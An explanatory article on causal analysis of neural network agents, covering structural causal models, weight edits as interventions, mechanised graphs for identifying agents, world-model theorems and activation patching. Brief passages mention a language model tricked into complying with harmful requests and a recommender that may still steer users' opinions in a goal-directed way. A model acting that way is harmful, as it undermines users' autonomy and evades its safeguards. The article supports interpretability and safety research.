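# Causal analysis of parameter changes in neural network agents

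## Background: a neural network agent as a causal model

A neural network agent is a program that chooses its actions by passing what it observes through a neural network, a series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters or weights, are set by training. The agent might be a language model that writes software, a program that steers a character through a maze, or a toy model with a single neuron. The weights and the current input produce internal signals, and together these three determine every decision the agent makes. Causal analysis of parameter changes is the study of what each contributes and how behaviour changes when training or a researcher alters the weights.

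The tools come from the theory of causality that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has developed since the 1990s, mainly for medicine and the social sciences. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Ortega, 2021) argued for applying them to AI agents because poorly understood systems lack the safety guarantees that deployment needs. Its method treats the agent as a black box and looks for simple causes of the agent's behaviour, such as a preference for green apples over red ones. Studying weights requires looking inside the agent as well.

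### Structural causal models

*An Introduction to Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2009) begins with the equation y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which could be misread as saying that symptoms cause diseases. A structural equation excludes that reading because it is an assignment, in which the values on the right determine the value on the left and not the reverse. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows next to such equations to show the direction. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly influence Y, with any strength. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim, because it means assuming that X has no direct influence on Y at all.

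A structural causal model extends this to any number of variables and any form of equation. In the definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts:

- outside inputs U (the "exogenous" variables), whose own causes the model leaves unexplained;
- internal variables V (the "endogenous" ones), which the model does explain;
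- one function for each internal variable, v = f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of its direct causes inside the model, its "parents";
- a probability distribution over the outside inputs.

The equations and the values of the outside inputs determine the values of all the other variables, provided no variable causes itself through a loop. The model's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation uses the first.

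One assumption carries most of the weight. The equations are autonomous, meaning that a change to one leaves the others as they were. An experiment then amounts to surgery on the model. The operator do(X=x) deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place and keeps the rest. Pearl's example is a chain in which a trait Z of a patient affects the treatment X, which affects the outcome Y:

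z = f(u₁), x = g(z, u₂), y = k(x, u₃).

The intervention do(X=x₀) replaces the middle equation with x = x₀. This removes the arrow from Z to X in the graph but keeps the arrow from X to Y, so the outcome Y still depends on X, which is now fixed at x₀. Z keeps its original distribution because it is upstream of X. P(Y | do(X=x₀)) is the distribution of outcomes if everyone received treatment x₀, whatever their traits.

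### Hard and soft interventions

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. A soft intervention replaces the variable's equation with another that may still depend on the variable's causes. Eberhardt and Scheines gave an early account of both in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* notes that a soft intervention is also called a "parameter change", a name that fits an edit to a network's weights well.

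*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-variable example. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention sets Y to true. A soft intervention changes the rule so that Y is true when X is at most 5. For X = 3, both interventions change Y from false to true, so an experimenter who tried only that digit could not tell which one had taken place. For X = 7, Y stays true under the hard intervention but becomes false under the soft one.

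Geiger and colleagues also define a broader class of edits that transform the old equation instead of discarding it. For example, an edit can negate the equation's output, and applying that edit twice restores the original model. Weight edits can be of either kind. Setting a weight to 2 discards its old value, so repeating the edit changes nothing, whereas doubling a weight uses the old value, so doubling a weight of 1 twice gives 4.

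The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention in Pearl's sense as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action. A weight change made by a training algorithm can therefore count as an intervention, just as a researcher's manual edit can.

### A one-neuron agent

Suppose an agent senses a smell of strength s, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Its only neuron computes h = w·s, with the weight w equal to 1. The agent moves right when h exceeds 1.5 and left otherwise. In the causal model of this agent, s is the outside input, h and the move are internal variables, and the graph is a chain from s to h to the move. The weight is a parameter in the equation for h.

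Now compare two edits. One is the hard intervention do(h=2). The other changes the weight to 2, which is a soft intervention on h.

| Smell s | Original (w = 1) | do(h=2) | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h = 0, left | h = 2, right | h = 0, left |
| 1 | h = 1, left | h = 2, right | h = 2, right |
| 2 | h = 2, right | h = 2, right | h = 4, right |

Under do(h=2), the agent goes right in all three cases because the edit cuts the link between the smell and h. Setting w = 2 keeps the link but doubles its strength, so the agent still goes left when there is no smell.

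Whether the two edits can be told apart depends on the input. At s = 1 they give the same move and the same value of h. At s = 2 neither changes the move. Their moves differ only when there is no smell (s = 0). The moves alone also don't reveal which parameter was changed. An agent with w = 1 and a threshold lowered from 1.5 to 0.75 makes the same moves as the agent with w = 2 for any smell, since 2s exceeds 1.5 exactly when s exceeds 0.75. These two agents can be distinguished by reading h, which at s = 0, 1 and 2 is 0, 2 and 4 in the agent with w = 2, and 0, 1 and 2 in the agent with the lower threshold.

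### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Each level has its own notation, and questions at each level can be asked about the smell agent with its original weight. We assume that the three smells are equally common.

Seeing, written P(y | x), concerns what an observation makes likely. If a researcher observes h = 2, the agent is certain to move right. Doing, written P(y | do(x)), concerns the result of an action. If the researcher sets h to 2 on every trial, the agent always goes right, compared with one trial in three when left alone. Imagining, written P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns what would have happened under a condition x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. On a trial where h was 1 and the agent went left, it would have gone right had h been 2.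 To work this out, the researcher recovers the outside input from what happened (s was 1), changes h to 2, and runs the remaining equations forward.

For this agent, seeing and doing give the same answer. In general the answers can differ widely, as in a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of these resistant patients also develop a symptom, and doctors mostly give the drug to people who have the symptom. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet the drug is harmful, since 25% of patients would survive if everyone received it and 40% would if nobody did. Every patient who took the drug and survived had the resistance, and nearly all of them had received the drug because of the symptom. The model can also be used to answer the third kind of question. Of the untreated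 patients who died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. No experiment could check that figure on those patients, because they have already died without treatment.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a version of this rule, showing that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels.

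*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels to a language model that sometimes refuses harmful requests. At the first level, the question is whether certain internal signals occur together with refusal. At the second, it is whether a researcher can cause refusal by changing those signals. At the third, it is what change to the signals would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a user tricked it into complying. Research papers often answer one of these questions but report the result as an answer to another.

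### From one neuron to a large network

An ordinary neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs. Several such layers in a row, each feeding all its outputs to the next, make a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If a is the list of activations in one layer, the next layer's activations are

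a′ = σ(Wa + b),

with W the weights, b the biases and σ the nonlinear function.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) describes a neural network in Pearl's terms. The network's architecture is the graph, the input nodes are the outside variables and the activations are the internal ones. The weights W, biases b and activation function σ make up the equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds that such a network has no internal randomness, so a given input and intervention determine every value in it. Asiaee classes zeroing a neuron as a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a different weighted sum plus a constant as a soft one. This model does not treat the weights as variables, but training determines their values, and a larger model can include them as variables.

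Language models mostly use a design known as the transformer. It handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it keeps a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer l is

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l,

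where a_l comes from an attention layer and m_l from an MLP. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which brings information from earlier positions to the current one. Only attention carries information between positions; an MLP works within a single position. At the end, a matrix converts the stream into one score for every possible next token. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. In an agent that chooses among moves instead of words, each move can have a logit.

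Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

To study the signals inside a network, researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from the activations of one layer, such as whether the model is about to refuse. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a list of n numbers. Researchers also steer networks by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. In the smell agent, the space has one dimension, h. Adding 1 to h gives 1, 2 and 3 for the three smells, so the agent moves left, right and right. The agent with w = 2 again makes the same moves,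 but a smell of 0.6 would separate the two because 0.6 + 1 is above the threshold of 1.5 and 2 × 0.6 is not. Steering by addition is a soft intervention because h still rises with the smell.

### What full access solves and what it leaves

In the drug example, resistance affected both who took the drug and who survived. Such a hidden common cause is called a confounder, and Pearl calls confounding the major obstacle to drawing causal conclusions from data. Collecting more data does not help, and Pearl argues in the earlier survey that no statistical method can detect or correct confounding without either an assumption about what causes what or an experiment.

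McGrath and colleagues call causal analysis of a neural network almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because the researcher knows the causal model down to each parameter, can read all its variables at once and can quickly carry out long chains of interventions. An intervention on an activation overrides whatever would normally have set it, so no common cause can distort the result. The researcher can even answer counterfactual questions, the third level, by running the same input through the same weights with one activation changed, whereas nobody can go back and treat a dead patient differently. If the network draws random numbers as it runs, these count as further outside inputs, and the researcher has to hold them fixed too.

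Confounding is again a problem if we only observe the network. Suppose the smell agent has a second neuron, g = s, and its move depends only on g. The value of h still predicts the move perfectly, because the smell determines both, so a probe on h would score 100%. But do(h=2) doesn't change the move, because h has no effect on it. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for refusal, where activations in one layer may predict refusal only because something in an earlier layer affects both. This is one possible reason why a probe can be accurate even though steering along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

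Confounding can also occur in data about the agent's surroundings. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe an agent that learns from clinic records which of two treatments to choose, without seeing the patients' ages. Physicians have given treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover under either treatment. When the example's free constant is 0.1, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. If all patients received the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and only 30% under treatment 1. An agent that relied on the recorded rates would therefore choose the worse treatment, and full access to its own network would not correct that mistake.

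Geiger and colleagues concede that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. There are too many of these facts to be useful as they stand. The language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, for example, has about 7 billion parameters. Testing groups of neurons adds many more possibilities. Bleher puts the number of possible links between separate groups among N neurons at the order of 3 to the power N, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 neurons. Researchers therefore look for a smaller description. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes the aim of explaining a network as finding a simplified causal model that keeps the relationships relevant to the task.

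It is not clear which variables a simplified model should use. One neuron may help represent several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many neurons, so setting a single neuron to a chosen value can disturb several concepts without isolating any. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers instead, and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse. The same uncertainty explains a disagreement about the third level. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a specific activation on a specific prompt, since a researcher can run the altered case. But the warning is fair for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody can set a concept to a new value without first knowing which numbers represent it.

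Components can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the state of another. Suppose the smell agent has two neurons that both equal s, and it goes right when either exceeds 1.5. Zeroing one neuron doesn't change any of the agent's moves, but zeroing both stops it from ever going right. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

In real networks the backup can be more active than that. When McGrath and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. In their simplest model of this self-repair, the output is y = x + f. Normally x equals the input u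 and f is zero, but if x is disturbed, f becomes u. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y equal to u. The experiment is free of confounding and its result is correct, but a researcher who concluded that x plays no role would be wrong, because x supplies the entire output in the undisturbed network.

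## Weight changes as interventions on an agent's decision rule

A causal model that treats the smell agent's weight as a constant in an equation cannot show why the weight has its present value, or what value training would have produced in a different environment. To answer those questions, the model must also include the rule that produces each variable as a variable with its own causes.

### Rules as variables

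*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed models of this kind for games between several players. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adapted them to systems whose players have not yet been identified, and called the result a mechanised structural causal model. The model's internal variables are of two kinds. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as what the agent observed, what it did and what resulted. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable, M_V, whose value is the rule by which V depends on its object-level parents.

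The graph has three kinds of edge:

- an object-level edge connects one event to another, such as an action to its outcome;
- a functional edge runs from each mechanism variable to the object-level variable it governs;
- a mechanism edge runs from one rule to another, and means that a change in the first rule changes the second.

Object-level edges may not form a loop. Mechanism edges may, because two players can each adjust to the other's rule.

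Mechanism edges conflict with the assumption that a structural causal model's equations are autonomous, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others. The assumption suits physics, where, for example, the law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in high and low countries. It fails for a firm that sets prices, because the firm's pricing rule changes when its customers become more sensitive to price. A mechanised model represents this dependence as an edge from the customers' buying rule to the firm's pricing rule.

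For a neural network agent, the mechanism variable of the action, M_D, is the network's policy, which the weights determine. Training makes this policy depend on the rules of the environment and the reward, and mechanism edges into M_D represent that dependence. A researcher who edits the weights by hand intervenes on M_D directly and overrides the result of training, which shows what a given decision rule does. Changing the training environment instead intervenes on a different mechanism variable and affects M_D through training, so it shows which rule the agent would learn in that environment. M_D is coarser than the weights because agents with different weights can have the same policy.

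### Changing a rule's numbers or its inputs

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, distinguish two ways of altering a rule. A parametric intervention replaces some of a variable's probabilities given its parents and keeps the graph unchanged. A structural intervention gives the variable different parents and matching new probabilities, as long as this creates no loop in the graph.

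Their example is an insurer that offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. Cautious drivers used to take the class more often than reckless ones. Once the discount exists, reckless drivers enrol as well, so attendance depends on caution in a new way, while the causes of accidents stay the same. If caution still influences attendance but with different probabilities, the change is parametric. If attendance no longer depends on caution at all, it is structural. Wang and colleagues ask how badly a fixed decision rule could perform under any change in a plausible set. For an undesirable event e, such as a false alarm, they define the worst case as

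max P′(e), taken over all the altered models P′ in the set.

Computing this exactly is hard, so their algorithms produce guaranteed upper and lower bounds. The decision rule stays the same while the world changes, as it does for a network deployed with frozen weights.

Edits to a network divide in the same way. Doubling the smell agent's weight changes a number in its rule, whereas setting the weight to zero removes the rule's dependence on smell. This distinction matters less in a large network, because shrinking a weight to a thousandth of its size has almost the same effect as deleting it, even though the arrow stays in the graph. Kenton and colleagues use a narrower term, "structural mechanism intervention", for a change of rule that leaves a variable no longer dependent on any of its object-level parents.

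### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their model with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

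A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of success is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Probability that cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds | Mouse that adapts | Mouse that always chooses right |
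|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the mechanised model, M_X represents how slippery the ice is and M_U represents how the cheese is placed. Both have mechanism edges into M_D, the mouse's decision rule. Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Choosing right rather than left raises the mouse's chance of getting the cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is initially 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Changing the sign of just one factor makes left the better choice. If both signs change, with p at 0.25 and q at 0.1, right is still better and gives a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. An experimenter who changed the ice and the cheese together in this way would therefore see no difference between a mouse that adapts and one that cannot.

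Whether a mouse adapts also depends on when the change comes. Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, made before the agents settle on their policies, from post-policy interventions, made afterwards and without the agents' knowledge. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with repeated rounds. Suppose the mouse can revise its rule only between rounds. If the experimenter changes how the cheese is placed in every round, the mouse has time to learn, and the experimenter measures its rule once learning has settled. This pre-policy intervention changes M_U, which affects the mouse's choice through M_D. If the experimenter instead waits until the rule has settled and moves the cheese in a single round, the intervention is post-policy. It changes only an object-level variable, and the mouse chooses right as before.

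For a network, the corresponding comparison is between altering a maze before training and altering it after the weights are frozen. The cheese's usual location can affect the agent's choice in one experiment and not in the other, and both results are correct. There are also cases in between. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to agents that each know about some interventions and not others.

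### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues build on this example to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition excludes objects that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Earlier work proposed identifying an agent by how much assuming a goal compresses the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what a system actually does, and so could classify the rock as an agent.

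A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it as before, so it fails the test. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that, in reinforcement learning, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it will not respond to a change in what its actions do. They count the network together with its training process as an agent, since training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy.

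But many networks adjust within an episode while their weights stay the same. A language model may read an error message from its first attempt and try something else. A mouse with a frozen rule and a memory of one round can also adjust. It starts by choosing right, then repeats its last choice if that brought cheese and switches if it did not. After the first round, it chooses right 70% of the time when the cheese is mostly on the right and 30% of the time when it is mostly on the left. It gets the cheese in 58% of later rounds in either case (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% and 30% for the mouse that always chooses right.

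Whether this mouse adapts its policy depends on how the modeller draws the graph. If earlier rounds appear as object-level variables that the mouse observes, the cheese influences the mouse only through object-level edges, so the rule never changes and the mouse is not an agent. If the model contains only a later round and treats earlier ones as part of the process that formed the rule, then M_D responds to M_U and the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the variables in the model. For a frozen network with memory, it is more informative to ask which changes it can detect during an episode and how fast it responds.

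*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an ideal response to distribution shift. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The paper represents changes in the environment as interventions, and its planner keeps probabilities both for the current state and for which change has occurred. A frozen network could in principle keep such probabilities in its activations.

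In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object instead that someone must label each variable by hand as a mechanism or an object-level variable, and that the result is only a yes or no. They propose a graded score that measures how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some random error, than by assuming that it acts at random. In one of their examples, a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is −0.50 under the best goal-based prediction and −0.69 under a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69.

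The score applies to frozen policies, but it does not replace the test of adaptation. The mouse on the ice that always chooses right scores 0.69 whether the cheese is mostly on the right or mostly on the left, because the measure gives reliably missing a goal the same score as reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark policies that do worse than chance. Even with the sign, the score describes behaviour in one environment at a time, so testing whether the policy would adapt still requires changing the environment.

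### Recovering the mechanism graph from experiments

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding agents by experiment, which has three stages.

1. For each pair of variables W and V, hold every other variable fixed by intervention, mechanisms included, and vary W. If the distribution of V ever changes, draw an edge from W to V.
2. For each mechanism edge from M_W to M_V, run two further tests. Make the object-level children of W ignore it, and check that M_V still responds to M_W. Then make the children of V ignore V, and check that the response disappears. An edge that passes both tests is "terminal".
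3. Label V a decision and W a utility wherever a terminal edge runs from M_W to M_V. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect to the same agent.

The edge from where the cheese is placed to the mouse's decision rule is terminal, but the edge from the ice to that rule is not. The mouse's position matters only as a means, because the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on its position. The mouse model has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other four. With a neural network, every test of an edge into M_D also requires retraining the network in an altered environment.

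The mechanism graph can show influences that the ordinary graph does not. One proposal for making a recommender system safer is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. In the ordinary graph this appears to work, because no path leads from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if the engineers fitted the click model to data from past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the click model, which changes the reward and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

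They prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions:

- decisions and utilities divide into separate connected groups, one for each agent;
- every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism;
- an agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one;
- only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges;
- the experimenter can set any mechanism to any deterministic rule.

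The first assumption fails when a human and a robot share a single utility, and the procedure then merges them into one agent. Trained networks are more likely to violate the second and third. Training rarely reaches the best possible policy, and two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end in different policies. An experimenter who compared one run from each environment could mistake that variation for a mechanism edge. Repeating the training with several sets of starting weights in each environment would reduce the risk but require more computing.

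### What robust agents must have learned

To adapt, the mouse on the ice needs to know how slippery the floor is and where the cheese tends to be. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove more generally that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

Their setting has one decision, one utility and a set of environment variables that includes all common causes. Regret (δ) is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy. The changes are "local interventions", which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as fixing it, shifting it by a constant or swapping true and false. An experimenter can carry these out without knowing the causal graph. A mixture of local interventions applies one at random, with chosen probabilities.

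If the agent's policy has regret of at most δ under every such mixture, then for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's policies determine the graph and the conditional probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. At δ = 0 the recovered model is exact. For small δ the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

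The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the utility through the environment, which is true of classifying images but not of moving through a maze. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, since otherwise one fixed policy would suffice everywhere, and that the experimenter knows the variables and the utility function. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

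The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) give a small example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent must guess a hidden variable A, which is 0 or 1, and earns 1 for a correct guess. Another variable, B, may influence A. A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0 and with probability 0.1 when B is 1, but the experimenter does not know these probabilities.

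The experimenter announces that they will set B to 0 with probability q and otherwise set A to 1. Guessing that A is 0 earns 0.7q on average, and guessing that A is 1 earns 0.3q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so an optimal agent guesses 1 when q is below 5/7 and 0 when it is above. The experimenter sees only the value of q at which the agent switches. If P is the unknown probability that A is 0 when B is set to 0, the agent switches where Pq = 1 − Pq, so P = 1/(2q) = 0.7. In a similar test that mixes setting B to 1 with setting A to 0, the agent switches at 5/9, so the probability that A is 1 when B is set to 1 is 0.9. Since A behaves differently under the two settings of B, B is a cause of A. In larger models, the experimenter starts with the variables next to the utility and works upstream, using each recovered probability to solve for the next.

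The example also shows that regret makes the experimenter's estimate of P less precise. If the agent may lose up to 0.07 by guessing wrongly, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.66 and q = 0.76, so the estimate lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

Richens and Everitt assumed that decisions do not affect the environment, but expected that this assumption could be removed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed it and applied the result to POMDPs, which brings it much closer to agents that act over many steps. However, their earlier workshop version requires the experimenter to already know the causal edges around the decision and the probabilities with which the decision affects its immediate consequences in the environment.

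The theorem concerns the agent's whole map from changes to policies, which matters for frozen networks. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the proof gives the agent the intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to detect it through its senses. Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem also covers an agent that infers the change and still meets the regret bound. That is correct, but the guessing agent above observes nothing, so it could not adapt unless it was told of the intervention. If a system adapts by retraining, its policies depend on the new training data. The theorem then implies that the causal model can be recovered from the data for all the environments taken together, but not that the weights of any one checkpoint contain it.

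A related theorem does apply to a single frozen policy, because it varies the agent's goal, which the policy receives as an input, and leaves the environment alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For any such agent, they show how to recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

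√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent, the bound is 0.1 when P = 0.5 and n = 51. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. For agents that pursue only immediate results, the method recovers nothing, and they prove that no other method could do better. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state.

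The two theorems use "world model" in different senses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". To pursue many goals, an agent must know what follows each action, but it does not need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, since the same transition probabilities usually fit either direction. It does need to know this to adapt to changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

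Neither theorem locates this knowledge inside the network. For this reason, the Alignment Forum post considers "world model" a misleading name. Economists can reconstruct a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person's brain stores one. Similarly, an experimenter can reconstruct a causal model from a policy without showing that the network uses it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their own theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Both theorems would apply equally to two networks with identical policies, even if one held a compact map of its environment in a single layer and the other spread the same facts over millions of weights.

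## Measuring which internal signals carry a decision

Experiments on an agent's policy can show that the agent has learned something about its environment, but not which internal signals turn that knowledge into a decision. Researchers look for those signals by changing activations while the network runs. The most common method, activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and leaves the weights unchanged.

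### Activation patching step by step

In its simplest form, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, the experiment needs two prompts and three runs of a language model.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the saved Eiffel Tower activation. Every later layer recomputes its output from the altered signal.

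If the output moves towards "Paris", the activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. For an agent in a maze, they use two observations instead of two prompts, and measure the agent's choice between two moves instead of two words.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so a change that raises both logits equally does not affect it. Let D₁ be the logit difference in the Eiffel Tower run, D₀ in the Colosseum run and D in the patched run. The normalised score is

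(D − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀).

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means this one activation reproduced the whole difference between the runs. The score is below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way and above 1 if it overshoots. If D₁ = 4, D₀ = −4 and D = 1, the score is 5/8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this kind of normalisation as standard.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe an experiment on a network that classifies sounds. They saved the first MLP's output while the network processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it into a run on the sound of rain. The vacuum cleaner's logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the second or third MLP instead also changed the answer, so the three layers cannot each supply a separate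 third of the decision. Their effects overlap because a saved activation from a later layer already contains what the earlier layers contributed.

The second input determines which components patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare several second inputs for a prompt about the Colosseum. A prompt about the Louvre changes the landmark, so patching locates the components that handle landmarks. An Italian translation changes the language but not the fact, so patching locates the components that register the language. Patching misses components that work the same way in both runs. For example, patching between a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and one about which country Joe Biden leads would miss any component that only makes the answer a country.

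What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Researchers call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and its partner "corrupted". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, called "denoising", tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, called "noising", tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablation needs no second input because it replaces the activation with zero or an average. It therefore disrupts everything the component does, not only its response to the one fact that differs between the inputs. Researchers can also remove the component's weights, which can give a different result from patching.

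### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching corresponds exactly to a quantity in the theory of mediation, which separates the effects of a cause by the route they take. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease, so the drug can act both directly and through a mediator, the aspirin.

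Let x₀ mean no drug and x₁ mean the drug. Y(x) is the outcome under x, and M(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient takes under x. Y(x₀, M(x₁)) is the outcome without the drug but with as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it. Averaged over patients, the three effects are:

- total effect = Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)
- direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀)
- indirect effect = Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀)

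Nobody can observe Y(x₀, M(x₁)) for a single patient, but the third run of a patching experiment measures it for a network. With x₁ as the clean input and x₀ as the corrupted one, denoising measures the indirect effect through the patched activation. The normalised score is this indirect effect divided by the total effect.

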